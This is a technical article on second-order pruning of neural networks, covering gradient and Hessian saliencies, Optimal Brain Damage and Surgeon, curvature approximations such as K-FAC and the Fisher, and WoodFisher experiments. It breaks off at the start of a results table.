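# Gradients and Hessians as measures of importance in neural networks: pruning weights and attributing behaviour

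## Gradients, Hessians and the cost of removing a weight

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Each weight multiplies a signal passing from one unit of the network to another. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of data. After training, engineers who want a smaller or faster network ask which weights it can do without, and removing those weights is called pruning. Researchers who want to explain what a network does ask a related question, called attribution, about which inputs, components, weights or training examples are responsible for a given output.

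Both questions can be tested directly by ablation, which means removing a component, running the network again and seeing what changes. But a language model can have billions of weights, so testing each one would take billions of runs, and testing every group of weights is infeasible. A saliency is an estimate of how much something matters that takes less computation. Many saliencies are calculated from the first derivatives of the loss, which make up the gradient, and the second derivatives, which make up the Hessian.

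A network with a single weight w can illustrate both the gradient and the Hessian. For an input x, it outputs w·x. Its only training example has x = 2 and the correct output 3, and the loss is half the squared error, L = ½(2w − 3)². When w = 1, the output is 2 and the loss is 0.5. The gradient, the slope of the loss as w changes, is 2(2w − 3) = −2, so raising w a little lowers the loss by about twice as much. The Hessian, which for a single weight is just the second derivative, is 4, so the slope increases by 4 for every unit increase in w.

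With many weights, the gradient becomes a list g with one slope per weight, and the Hessian becomes a square table H. Its entry H_ij measures how fast the slope for weight i changes as weight j moves. The diagonal entries H_ii measure how sharply the loss curves when only weight i moves, and the off-diagonal entries measure how pairs of weights interact.

### Scores from the Taylor expansion

A Taylor expansion predicts a function near a point from its derivatives at that point. If d is the list of changes to the weights, the expansion of the loss to second order is

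ΔL ≈ g·d + ½ d·H·d

Deleting weight i means setting it to zero, so d is −w_i for that weight and zero for all the others. The prediction shrinks to

ΔL ≈ −g_i·w_i + ½·H_ii·w_i²

For the one-weight network this gives an increase of 2 + 2 = 4. Setting w = 0 does raise the loss by 4, from 0.5 to 4.5. The match is exact because this loss is a parabola, so it has no higher-order terms.

*Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla) defines the saliency of a weight as the change in the training objective caused by deleting that weight, and estimates it with this expansion. The common pruning scores are all versions of the expansion with parts omitted.

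Keeping only the first term gives the first-order score, |g_i·w_i|, which needs only an ordinary gradient. This score cannot detect a weight's importance where training is supposed to end, because the gradient there is zero. At w = 1.5 the toy network fits its example perfectly, so the gradient and the score are both zero, yet deleting the weight raises the loss from 0 to 4.5.

If we instead assume that training has reached a minimum, the gradient is zero and the remaining term is ½·H_ii·w_i², the score used in Optimal Brain Damage. For the toy network at w = 1.5, this gives ½·4·2.25 = 4.5, which is correct. Adding up these scores over many weights also assumes that H is diagonal and the weights do not interact.

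If the loss also curves equally in every direction, H is a multiple of the identity matrix and every H_ii is the same number. Ranking by ½·H_ii·w_i² is then the same as ranking by the size of the weight, which is magnitude pruning. Hassibi and Stork's *Second order derivatives for network pruning* describes magnitude methods as assuming an isotropic Hessian and Optimal Brain Damage as assuming a diagonal one. The harm done by assuming equal curvature depends on how uneven the curvature is. Deleting a weight of 0.5 with curvature 100 raises the loss by 12.5, while deleting a weight of 2 with curvature 0.01 raises it by 0.02. Magnitude pruning would remove the first and keep the second.

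In *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning*, Laurent, Ballas and colleagues (2020) argue for keeping both the gradient and Hessian terms. Modern training often uses early stopping or other methods to prevent overfitting, and then there is no reason to expect a zero gradient. They take the absolute value of the sum because they aim to preserve the loss rather than lower it.

### Substitutes for the Hessian

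The number of entries in the Hessian is the square of the number of weights. The network in *Optimal Brain Damage* had about 2,600 weights, so its Hessian had 6.5 million entries. For a model with 7 billion weights, the Hessian would have 49 billion billion entries and take up roughly 100 exabytes at two bytes each. Because the matrix is symmetric, only about half of the entries need to be stored, but that would still take about 50 exabytes.

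Storing the curvature matrix is a bigger obstacle than computing derivatives. Martens and Grosse (2015) note in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* that multiplying the matrix by a given vector takes about as much computation as a gradient, and doesn't require storing the matrix. But a score that needs the matrix's diagonal or inverse takes more than a few such products, so pruning methods use substitutes.

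The Gauss-Newton matrix drops part of the Hessian. For a squared-error loss, the chain rule splits the Hessian H into two sums over the training examples. The first contains only first derivatives of the network's output, and the second contains second derivatives of the output, each multiplied by the error on that example. The Gauss-Newton matrix is the first sum. If the errors are small, the second sum is small too, and for a perfect fit the Gauss-Newton matrix equals the Hessian. A generalized version covers other losses by inserting the curvature of the loss with respect to the output. For the usual losses it never has negative curvature, though the true Hessian can, so a score built on it never predicts that deleting a weight will reduce the loss merely because the loss curves downwards. Much of what pruning papers write as H is in practice this matrix, and Laurent and colleagues report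 that this is true of Optimal Brain Damage.

In the Fisher information matrix, the entry for weights i and j is the average product of two slopes, the derivatives of a label's log-probability with respect to each weight. The average is taken over inputs and over labels drawn from the distribution the network predicts for each input. For squared error and for the cross-entropy loss of ordinary classifiers, the Fisher equals the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix, so it approximates the Hessian equally well.

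Many programs use the true labels from the training set instead of drawing labels from the model, which gives the empirical Fisher. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) shows that the empirical Fisher need not capture curvature at all. If we treat the toy network's squared error as coming from a Gaussian model with variance 1, its Fisher is 4 for every value of w, the same as its Hessian. Its empirical Fisher is 4 times the squared error, which is 36 at w = 0, 4 at w = 1, and 0 at w = 1.5, where the fit is perfect. Similarly, a large network that fits its training data almost perfectly has an empirical Fisher close to zero, even though its Hessian generally is not.

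The two Fishers do converge at the minimum if the model can represent the true distribution of the data and there is enough data to find it. Kunstner and colleagues think that unlikely for networks with far more weights than examples. They also remove the usual excuse, since one drawn label per input gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher at the same price. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) had already judged the empirical version "considerably less useful" as a curvature matrix. None of this proves that a pruning score built on it must fail. A score only has to put the weights in a good order, and a matrix that is wrong in scale can still do that. It does mean that good results with the empirical Fisher are weak evidence for the value of curvature. (Statisticians sometimes use "empirical Fisher" for what machine-learning papers call simply the Fisher,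 so the name alone does not settle which matrix someone computed.)

Each of these matrices is still as large as the Hessian, so a second kind of shortcut is to keep only some of the entries. A diagonal approximation keeps one number per weight and drops all interactions between weights. A block approximation keeps the interactions within each block, typically one layer, and drops those between blocks. Even a block can be too big, since a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix holds about 17 million weights and its block has about 280 trillion entries.

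K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, is Martens and Grosse's way of compressing such a block. Let a be the vector of activations entering a layer and b the gradient of the loss at the layer's outputs, before the nonlinearity. Backpropagation gives the gradient for the weight from input j to output i as b_i·a_j. The Fisher entry for two weights of the layer, one from j to i and one from l to k, is therefore the average of b_i·b_k·a_j·a_l. K-FAC replaces this average of a product by a product of averages: the average of b_i·b_k times the average of a_j·a_l. Collect the first kind in a matrix G, the gradient covariance, and the second in a matrix A, the activation covariance, and the whole block becomes

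F ≈ G ⊗ A

where ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which pairs every entry of G with every entry of A. For the layer above, two matrices of 17 million entries each stand in for 280 trillion. The inverse is cheap as well, because the inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the two inverses. (Martens and Grosse write A ⊗ G. The order depends only on whether one flattens the weight matrix by columns or by rows.)

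The replacement would be exact if activations and output gradients varied independently in the relevant sense, but they do not. Martens and Grosse call it "a major approximation" that probably never becomes exact under realistic assumptions. They defend it with an experiment on a small digit classifier, in which the approximate matrix reproduced the coarse structure of the exact one. The approximation is now widely used. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) lists optimization, pruning, merging models and tracing behaviour to training data among its applications. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) uses it to split a model's weights into components.

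### Where the expansion breaks down

A Taylor expansion is accurate near the point where it is taken, but deleting a weight is not a small step. If the toy network instead outputs tanh(w), which flattens out towards 1 as w grows, and the right answer is 1, then the loss and both its derivatives are almost zero at w = 3. The second-order formula predicts that deleting the weight will raise the loss by about 0.001, but the true increase is 0.5. The loss is nearly flat around w = 3, and its slope and curvature there don't reveal the steep rise closer to w = 0.

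The other weak point is adding up scores to estimate the effect of deleting several weights. Suppose a network has two weights that both receive the input 1, so its output is w_1 + w_2. If both weights are 1 and the right answer is 2, each weight has a score of ½, but deleting both raises the loss by 2, twice the sum of the scores. If the weights are 1 and −1 and the right answer is 0, each again has a score of ½, but deleting both leaves the loss unchanged. The off-diagonal entries of H account for the whole difference. Hassibi and Stork found that these entries were comparable in size to the diagonal ones in every problem they examined, though their networks were tiny by present standards.

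Le Cun and colleagues found that the sum of the scores tracked the real loss in their digit recognizer until they had deleted about 800 weights, roughly 30 per cent of the total. Beyond that the two diverged, which they attributed to the neglected interactions and to higher-order terms that become significant as larger weights are deleted.

The obvious remedy is to prune in many small steps and recompute the scores after each. Laurent and colleagues tested this on three image classifiers, removing between 95 and 99 per cent of the weights with no training between steps. Going from one step to 140 drastically reduced the damage for every score that uses derivatives. They also tested adding a penalty for removing large weights to the score. With a single step and no penalty, the Optimal Brain Damage score failed in all five repetitions. A large enough penalty turns any of the scores into magnitude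 pruning, so the choice between magnitude and curvature is partly a matter of degree.

The table shows the change in training loss immediately after pruning in 140 steps, averaged over five runs (lower is better). The Gauss-Newton diagonal replaces H_ii.

| Network and data | Magnitude | Curvature term only | Gradient term only | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, MNIST digits | 2.02 | 1.83 | 1.17 | 1.05 |
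| VGG11, CIFAR-10 photographs | 1.84 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 18-layer residual network, CIFAR-10 | 2.23 | 1.95 | 1.36 | 1.22 |

Derivatives clearly help here. Adding curvature to the gradient helps little, and on the two larger networks the gap between the last two columns is within the spread of the runs. The curvature-only score does poorly because it assumes a zero gradient, which is no longer true once the first step has moved the network off its minimum. The comparison with magnitude pruning in the first column may favour the derivative scores, because the table reports them at their best penalty strength, while magnitude pruning had nothing to tune.

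### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A pruning method combines a score with many other decisions, and published comparisons often vary several of these at once. In *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020) reviewed 81 papers and found that a quarter did not compare their method with any other, and another quarter compared it with only one. The most common pairing of dataset and architecture appeared in 22 of the 81 papers.

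How a pruning method adjusts the surviving weights can matter more than how it scores weights for removal. In the network with two weights of 1, deleting one raises the loss by ½ if the other stays at 1, but doesn't raise it at all if the other is increased to 2. A method that scores with the Hessian and also adjusts the survivors may therefore beat magnitude pruning entirely because of the adjustment. The only way to find out is to compare it with magnitude pruning that uses the same adjustment.

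Some pruning methods remove the same share of weights from every layer, while others rank all the network's weights in one list. Blalock and colleagues report that a uniform share per layer tends to do worse than a global list or a deliberately chosen share for each layer. A global list suits magnitude less well than the derivative scores, because magnitude depends on the scale of each layer's weights. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) points out that when batch normalization (a step that rescales a layer's outputs) follows a layer, all the layer's weights can be multiplied by a positive constant without changing the network's predictions. Multiplying them by ten makes every magnitude in the layer ten times larger, but it also makes the gradient ten times smaller and the second derivative a hundred times smaller, so g_i·w_i and H_ii·w_i²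 don't change. All three scores still rank the weights within the layer in the same order, but a global ranking by magnitude now removes fewer weights from this layer and more from the others, even though the network's predictions are the same.

The schedule covers the number of pruning steps and any training between or after them. Comparing the 140-step result above with a method that pruned in one step would be misleading. Training after pruning can also erase a difference between methods. On both CIFAR-10 networks, Laurent and colleagues found that the two-term score's advantage over magnitude in training loss disappeared after one epoch, a single pass through the training data. Researchers comparing methods therefore have to state whether they measured the network before or after such training, and give every method the same amount.

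Data and compute belong on the list because the scores need different amounts of each. Magnitude needs neither examples nor a backward pass. For the derivative scores, Laurent and colleagues drew 1,000 training examples at each step; the full training set gave no better results, and smaller samples gave worse ones. *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* (2023) sorts the comparisons in the literature by strictness. The loosest require only the same dataset and network at the same compression rate, and early papers did not even start from the same trained model. Stricter ones fix the number of pruning epochs and the learning-rate schedule, and the strictest fix the total computation of pretraining, pruning and fine-tuning. Under the strictest rule, magnitude pruning can use the computation it saves on derivatives for further training.

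## Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon

Yann Le Cun, John Denker and Sara Solla developed Optimal Brain Damage (OBD) at AT&T Bell Laboratories in 1989 and tested it on a network that read handwritten zip codes. They mainly wanted better accuracy on new data. A network with too many weights for its training set tends to fit noise in that set, and one with too few cannot represent the task, so they looked for a way to remove weights from a trained network until it reached a better balance. Babak Hassibi and David Stork developed Optimal Brain Surgeon (OBS) about three years later. It uses the same expansion of the loss but includes the interactions between weights, which OBD ignores, and it adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each deletion.

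### Three assumptions and a loop

Le Cun and colleagues derive the score from the previous section, ½·H_ii·w_i², from three assumptions. The "diagonal" assumption is that weights do not interact, the "extremal" assumption is that training has ended at a local minimum, and the "quadratic" assumption is that higher-order terms are negligible. At a minimum no H_ii can be negative, so the method never predicts that deleting a weight will lower the loss.

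The procedure is a loop:

1. Train a reasonably large network until it solves the task.
2. Compute H_ii for every weight, and from it the score.
3. Delete some of the weights with the lowest scores, fixing them at zero.
4. Train again, and return to step 2.

Retraining lets the remaining weights adjust to the deletions. It also brings the network back to a minimum, so the extremal assumption holds again for the next round of scoring. The recipe does not specify how many weights to delete in each round.

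### Computing the diagonal by a backward pass

Each unit i of the network adds up its weighted inputs, a_i = Σ_j w_ij·x_j, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function f, so its output is x_i = f(a_i). The weight w_ij affects the loss only through the sum a_i, and changes that sum in proportion to x_j. Its second derivative is therefore

∂²L/∂w_ij² = c_i·x_j²

where c_i is the second derivative of the loss with respect to a_i. The task is now to find one number c_i for each unit. For an output unit with target d_i and squared error (d_i − x_i)², it comes straight from the loss:

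c_i = 2f′(a_i)² − 2(d_i − x_i)·f″(a_i)

For the earlier units, the calculation runs backwards from layer to layer, as backpropagation does for the gradient:

c_i = f′(a_i)²·Σ_k w_ki²·c_k + f″(a_i)·Σ_k w_ki·∂L/∂a_k

The sums run over the units k that receive the output of unit i. Averaging the results over the training examples gives the diagonal of H, and takes about as much computation as a gradient. Le Cun and colleagues note that one can sometimes leave out the terms containing f″, which ensures that no estimate is negative. Suppose an output unit has c = 0.5 and receives a weight of 2 from a hidden unit with f′ = 0.5. Without the f″ term, the hidden unit has c = 0.25·4·0.5 = 0.5, and an incoming weight that multiplies an input of 3 has a second derivative of 0.5·9 = 4.5.

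This backward pass is itself an approximation. *Revisiting Scalable Hessian Diagonal Approximations for Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (Elsayed, Farrahi and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact version, which has a term for every pair of units in the next layer, so the computation grows with the square of that layer's width. Dropping the pairs of different units gives the faster formula above. With squared error, the output units do not interact, so the formula is exact for the last hidden layer, but it can introduce errors in every layer below. OBD therefore neglects interactions between units when it computes H_ii and between weights when it adds up the scores.

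Elsayed and colleagues also measured how closely approximations of the Hessian diagonal match the exact values, using small digit classifiers with three hidden layers of 32 units. The most accurate estimate came from a version of the backward pass that starts from the exact diagonal at the output layer. It was more accurate than estimators based on random sampling, even when those averaged 50 samples. The original version, which also approximates the diagonal at the output layer, was much less accurate on these classifiers. They did not test how much such errors change the ranking of weights for pruning.

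### The zip code experiment

The network had about 100,000 connections but only 2,578 free parameters, because many connections shared weights. For each shared weight, Le Cun and colleagues added up the second derivatives of the error with respect to its connections, leaving out the cross terms between connections that the exact second derivative would contain. They trained the network on about 9,300 handwritten and printed digits and tested it on 3,350 others.

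Deleting parameters in order of their OBD score raised the loss much less than deleting them in order of magnitude. Deleting them at random raised it so much that the curve would not fit on the same graph. The summed scores stayed close to the real loss for about 800 deletions and then fell below it, so the method underestimated the damage from heavier pruning.

With retraining, the loss on both the training and the test digits stayed almost unchanged until about 1,500 parameters, roughly 60 per cent of the total, had been deleted. Le Cun and colleagues show the effect of retraining only for OBD. Their comparison is good evidence that choosing weights to delete by curvature worked better than choosing them by magnitude in this network, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage would remain if both pruned networks had the same retraining.

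"Optimal Brain Damage" also describes using the scores to redesign a network by hand. Charts of the scores for an earlier digit recognizer with 10,000 parameters showed large groups that looked expendable, and the researchers removed the entire second-to-last layer, which halved the number of parameters. The squared error rose tenfold on the training set and by 50 per cent on the test set, but the network misclassified fewer test digits than before. In total, this kind of redesign reduced the number of parameters by a factor of four, and automatic deletion reduced it by a further factor of slightly more than two.

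### Deriving Optimal Brain Surgeon

Hassibi and Stork keep the assumptions of a minimum and a quadratic loss but allow H to have off-diagonal entries. They ask which change to all the other weights minimizes the increase in loss when weight q is set to zero.

Let d be the list of changes to the weights, and let e_q be a list with a 1 in position q and zeros elsewhere. The problem is to minimize ½ d·H·d subject to the condition e_q·d + w_q = 0, which says that the change in weight q cancels its present value. A Lagrange multiplier turns this into a problem without a condition. It is an extra unknown, λ, that multiplies the condition, and the product joins the quantity to be minimized:

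½ d·H·d + λ(e_q·d + w_q)

Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives H·d + λe_q = 0, and so d = −λH⁻¹e_q, where H⁻¹ is the inverse of H. Entry q of this list is −λ[H⁻¹]_qq. The condition requires it to equal −w_q, so λ = w_q/[H⁻¹]_qq. Putting this value back gives the best change for all the weights at once:

d = −(w_q/[H⁻¹]_qq)·H⁻¹e_q

Substituting d into ½ d·H·d gives the cost of the deletion after the other weights have adjusted, which is the OBS saliency:

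L_q = w_q²/(2[H⁻¹]_qq)

The OBD score uses H_qq, while the OBS score uses 1/[H⁻¹]_qq. H_qq is the curvature along weight q when every other weight is held fixed, and 1/[H⁻¹]_qq is the curvature when the other weights adjust to minimise the loss. If the loss curves upwards in every direction, 1/[H⁻¹]_qq is never larger than H_qq. If H is diagonal, the two are equal, the other weights do not change, and OBS reduces to OBD.

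### A worked example with four weights

Suppose a network at a minimum has weights w = (1, 1.5, 1.2, 0.5). The diagonal of H is (2, 2, 0.8, 10), the entry linking weights 1 and 2 is 1.8, and all other off-diagonal entries are zero. The positive entry means that weights 1 and 2 have much the same effect, so lowering one while raising the other by a similar amount hardly affects the loss.

| Weight | Value | H_ii | [H⁻¹]_ii | OBD score | OBS score |
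|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2 | 2.63 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.63 | 2.25 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.576 | 0.576 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.10 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Magnitude pruning deletes weight 4, the smallest, which raises the loss by 1.25 because the curvature there is high. OBD deletes weight 3, which raises the loss by 0.576. OBS deletes weight 1 and moves weight 2 from 1.5 to 2.4, which together raise the loss by 0.19. Without the change to weight 2, deleting weight 1 would have raised the loss by 1.00, more than OBD's deletion did.

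Retraining would have found the same update. Once weight 1 is deleted, increasing weight 2 reduces the loss, and gradient descent would raise weight 2 to 2.4. For an exactly quadratic loss with a single minimum, training to the minimum after a deletion always gives the same surviving weights as the OBS formula. In that case, the update saves only training time, and any lasting difference between the methods comes from which weight they delete. Retraining doesn't help magnitude pruning in this example because no other weight interacts with weight 4, so deleting it still increases the loss by 1.25.

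The example also shows why OBS deletes one weight at a time. Weights 1 and 2 have the lowest OBS scores, which add up to 0.62, but deleting both raises the loss by 5.95. Each score is low only because the other weight can be adjusted to compensate. After weight 1 is deleted, the score of weight 2 rises from 0.43 to 5.76, and weight 3 is the next to be deleted. Hassibi and Stork therefore recompute the inverse Hessian after every deletion and stop when the lowest score is no longer small compared with the loss.

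### Building the inverse from examples

Inverting a large matrix from scratch is slow, and before pruning H often has no usable inverse, because some combinations of weights have no effect on the loss. Hassibi and Stork avoid both problems by replacing H with its Gauss-Newton version. For a network with one output, this is the average over the P training examples of X·Xᵀ, where X is the column of derivatives of the output with respect to each weight and Xᵀ is the same list written as a row. They start from a small multiple of the identity matrix, αI, whose inverse is trivial, and then add the examples one by one. A standard identity updates the inverse each time:

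H⁻¹_new = H⁻¹ − (H⁻¹·X·Xᵀ·H⁻¹)/(P + Xᵀ·H⁻¹·X)

For the one-weight network of the previous section, X = 2 and P = 1, and the formula turns 1/α into 1/(α + 4). Hassibi and Stork used α between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴, which makes the result almost exactly 1/4, the inverse of the true Hessian. α also penalizes large changes to the weights, which helps keep the expansion valid.

They give a second reason for dropping the part of the Hessian that depends on the remaining errors. A network that has learned its training data has usually also learned some noise, and they argue that the full Hessian would penalize changes that make the network fit this noise less closely. The Gauss-Newton version measures only how far the network's outputs move from their current values.

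### XOR, MONK's and NETtalk

The smallest test was XOR, a function of two binary inputs that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Hassibi and Stork trained a network with two hidden units and nine weights to zero error, then used magnitude pruning, OBD and OBS to delete one weight each. Each method chose a different weight. After OBS deleted its weight and updated the others, the network still had zero error without retraining. The networks pruned by magnitude and OBD could no longer learn XOR, even with retraining. From other random starting points, magnitude pruning and OBD sometimes chose correctly and OBS always did, though Hassibi and Stork do not report how many starting points they tried.

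The MONK's problems are three small artificial classification tasks that researchers had used to compare learning algorithms. The best performer in that comparison was a network trained with weight decay, a penalty that pushes weights towards zero during training. Networks pruned with OBS matched its accuracy with far fewer weights.

| Problem | Test accuracy of both networks | Weights with weight decay | Weights after OBS |
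|---|---|---|---|
| MONK 1 | 100% | 58 | 14 |
| MONK 2 | 100% | 39 | 15 |
| MONK 3 | 97.2% | 39 | 4 |

These results show that most of the weights were unnecessary and that OBS could find a small set that was enough. They provide little evidence on whether OBS is better than OBD or magnitude pruning, because the comparison includes neither. Hassibi and Stork also suggest that a person or a program may be able to use networks this small to extract the logical rules that generated the data.

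Hassibi and Stork's largest case was NETtalk, a network that converts English spelling into speech sounds. They trained a version with 5,546 weights, pruned it to 2,438, retrained it, and pruned it again to 1,560, a total reduction of 72 per cent. Test error fell from 5,259 to 4,701, or about 11 per cent, in units that the paper does not define. Pruning is often described as reducing NETtalk from 18,000 weights to 1,560, but the larger figure comes from Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg's original network, which was more than three times the size of the one Hassibi and Stork pruned. Because they retrained the network partway through, the compensating updates alone did not produce the final result. They report no NETtalk network pruned by another method.

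### Direct comparisons of the two methods

*Optimal Brain Surgeon: Extensions and performance comparisons*, a follow-up paper by Hassibi, Stork and colleagues, compares both methods on the same networks. One network had 64 weights and sorted noisy five-number inputs into two categories, with 1,000 training and 1,000 test examples. OBD included 60 passes of retraining after each deletion, while OBS included none. OBD had a slightly lower training loss at first, because the network had not quite reached a minimum and retraining was still improving it. After that, OBS did better until it had removed 24 weights, when its training loss got worse, possibly because the quadratic approximation had broken down. Test error under OBS fell until 22 weights were gone, while under OBD it drifted upwards.

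A second network, with 65 weights, set a control voltage in a photocopier. Its test error was 0.0124 before pruning. With 34 weights left, the error was 0.012 with OBS and 0.023 with OBD.

Hassibi and colleagues reason that if OBD has a higher training loss than OBS even after retraining, it must have deleted the wrong weights. That would follow if each round of retraining reached a minimum, but they also say that training this network to a minimum took prohibitively long, so 60 passes may have been too few. The test errors are even harder to interpret, because they think retraining made the OBD networks fit the noise in the training set again. If so, part of the gap in test error came from retraining and would have appeared even if both methods had deleted the same weights. Testing OBD's choice of weights with the OBS update, and OBS's choice with retraining, would have separated the effect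 of which weights were deleted from the effect of retraining.

They also tried a version of OBS that needs less computation because it keeps only the five directions in weight space in which the loss is flattest. On the MONK's problems, it left 28, 27 and 11 weights, while full OBS left 14, 16 and 4 in the same experiment. At least on these tasks, much of the benefit of OBS depended on parts of the matrix that the approximation discarded.

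### From dozens of weights to millions

Small networks are good for testing the mathematics because one can compute the whole Hessian and check a prediction by deleting the weight. The XOR experiment proves that a small weight can be indispensable and that ignoring interactions between weights can lead to a deletion that no retraining will repair. It doesn't show how often this happens in large networks. The XOR network has only nine weights, so one bad deletion can leave it unable to solve the task. A network with millions of weights has more ways to compensate and may tolerate many imperfect choices if it is trained enough afterwards.

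Even on small networks, magnitude pruning worked better than the XOR example suggests. *Evaluating Pruning Methods* (Thimm and Fiesler, 1995) reports about 20,000 simulations on nine datasets, using networks without hidden layers whose units receive products of inputs. It compares five methods that need little computation, and leaves out OBD and OBS. Removing the smallest weights worked as well as a statistical test that needed more computation. Two methods that estimate a network's sensitivity to each deletion often left networks at least twice as large as magnitude pruning did. However, the magnitude method also partly compensated for each deletion by adding the deleted connection's average signal to the receiving unit's bias.

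*Pruning of a Large Network by Optimal Brain Damage and Surgeon* (1995) applied approximate versions of OBD and OBS to a larger network, which predicted which stretches of DNA code for proteins. OBD was preferable for this network because it removed more weights with less computation. Scoring each deletion more accurately may not be worthwhile if the same computing time would allow many more rounds of rougher scoring.

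Laurent and colleagues give some idea of how OBD compares with magnitude pruning on networks larger than its inventors could test, with 260,000 to several million weights. They pruned each network heavily, then retrained it for as long as they had originally trained it. The table shows the increase in error rate on held-out data over the unpruned network's, in percentage points, with the spread over five runs.

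| Network and data | Magnitude | OBD |
|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, MNIST digits | 2.4 ± 0.3 | 2.0 ± 0.1 |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.2 ± 0.2 | −0.1 ± 0.2 |
| 18-layer residual network, CIFAR-10 | 0.2 ± 0.2 | 0.2 ± 0.2 |

The choice of weights still mattered, since random deletion left both CIFAR-10 networks at 90 per cent error, no better than guessing, even after retraining. But among sensible ways of choosing weights, using curvature improved results by at most a few tenths of a percentage point. The experiment did not include OBS, so it does not show whether the Hessian's off-diagonal entries would have helped more.

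The original OBS is unworkable for networks the size of VGG11, which has 9.7 million weights. Even half of its symmetric Hessian would have about 47 trillion entries, and pruning 95 per cent of the weights one at a time would mean recomputing the inverse more than nine million times. *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations* (2026) describes exact inversion as typically infeasible, and later methods based on OBS either approximate the inverse or prune one layer at a time.

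## Second-order pruning of image and language networks, 2017 to 2025

In 2017, Dong, Chen and Pan adapted OBS to larger image classifiers with L-OBS, which gives each layer its own objective and therefore its own, smaller Hessian. In *WoodFisher*, Singh and Alistarh (2020) returned to the loss of the whole network and estimated its curvature from gradients. Their main tests used ResNet-50, which has 25.5 million weights, and MobileNetV1, which is designed for phones and has about 4.2 million. Both classifiers were trained on the ImageNet photographs.

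### An inverse built one gradient at a time

WoodFisher replaces the Hessian with the empirical Fisher and builds the inverse by the same recursion as Hassibi and Stork. Where they used derivatives of the network's output, it uses g_n, the gradient of the loss on training example n, written as a column. A classifier with 1,000 outputs would need 1,000 lists of output derivatives per image, while the loss has only one gradient. The matrix starts as λI, a small multiple of the identity, and each of the N examples adds one term:

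F_n = F_{n−1} + (1/N)·g_n·g_nᵀ

Each addition has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. For such a change, the Woodbury identity gives the new inverse directly from the old one:

F_n⁻¹ = F_{n−1}⁻¹ − (F_{n−1}⁻¹·g_n·g_nᵀ·F_{n−1}⁻¹)/(N + g_nᵀ·F_{n−1}⁻¹·g_n)

In a small example with two weights, two training examples and λ = 1 (the real runs used 0.00001), the inverse Fisher matrix starts as the identity. If the first gradient is (2, 2), the denominator is 2 + 8 = 10, and the inverse becomes 0.6 on the diagonal and −0.4 off it. If the second is (1, −1), the denominator is 2 + 2 = 4, and the inverse ends at 0.35 on the diagonal and −0.15 off it. Directly inverting the final Fisher matrix, which has 3.5 on the diagonal and 1.5 off it, gives the same answer. If weight 1 has the value 1, the OBS formulas give an estimated increase in loss of 1/(2·0.35) ≈ 1.43 from deleting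 it, and raise weight 2 by 0.15/0.35 ≈ 0.43 to compensate.

The recursion removes the need to invert a large matrix, but the result is still as big as the Hessian. For ResNet-50 it would have about 650 trillion entries. Singh and Alistarh therefore divide each layer's weights into blocks and ignore all interactions between blocks. Blocks of 2,000 weights reduce the total to about 51 billion entries, and the program works through the blocks one at a time. The running time is proportional to the product of the number of gradients, the block size and the number of weights, so it grows linearly with the size of the network. In their tests on a small classifier, larger blocks always improved the pruned network, but even blocks of 100 weights gave a clear gain over magnitude pruning.

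A few hundred gradients were enough if each was averaged over many images. In one test, half the weights of ResNet-50 were removed in one shot. Accuracy was 48.8 per cent when the estimate used 80 gradients from single images, and 73.7 per cent when it used 80 gradients each averaged over 400 images. Both estimates required the same number of updates to the inverse, but the second used 32,000 images.

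Kunstner and colleagues object that the empirical Fisher can vanish when a network fits its data well. Singh and Alistarh reply that individual gradients did not vanish in their networks. They also plotted the empirical Fisher and the Hessian for small classifiers and found a similar pattern at a different scale. A difference in scale alone does not change the ranking of the weights or the OBS update, apart from the effect of λ. But they compared the plots by eye, and one of the networks classified only 41.8 per cent of its test images correctly, so it was far from the perfect fit that Kunstner and colleagues had in mind. Better evidence is that drawing the labels from the model, as the true Fisher requires, made little difference to the pruning results.

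WoodFisher also differs from OBS by deleting many weights at once. It scores each weight as if it were the only one being deleted, deletes those with the lowest scores, and adds up the updates calculated for each deletion. In the four-weight example of the previous section, WoodFisher could delete weights 1 and 2 together, although each had a low score only because the other could replace it.

### Accuracy before and after retraining

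Curvature helped a great deal when the pruned network was not retrained. On ResNet-20, a classifier with about 300,000 weights trained on CIFAR-10, WoodFisher beat global magnitude pruning by about 5 percentage points when both removed 70 per cent of the weights, and by about 10 points at 80 per cent. Ranking weights by the diagonal of the Fisher matrix did worse than ranking them by magnitude at every sparsity above 30 per cent, so the benefit came from the interactions between weights. WoodFisher uses these interactions both to choose which weights to delete and to adjust the rest, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

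WoodFisher also beat magnitude pruning in one-shot tests on ResNet-50 and MobileNetV1, and it beat L-OBS on ResNet-50. Recomputing the inverse partway through pruning improved the ResNet-50 results further. Removing half the weights lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 2.4 points, but it lowered the accuracy of MobileNetV1, a smaller network, from 71.8 per cent to about 32.

Gradual pruning alternates between deleting weights and training the network. Singh and Alistarh deleted some of ResNet-50's weights every five epochs until epoch 40, then continued training until epoch 100. They took this schedule from earlier work on magnitude pruning and changed only the pruning rule. The ResNet-50 figures below are averages of two runs.

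| Network | Sparsity | Global magnitude | WoodFisher | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
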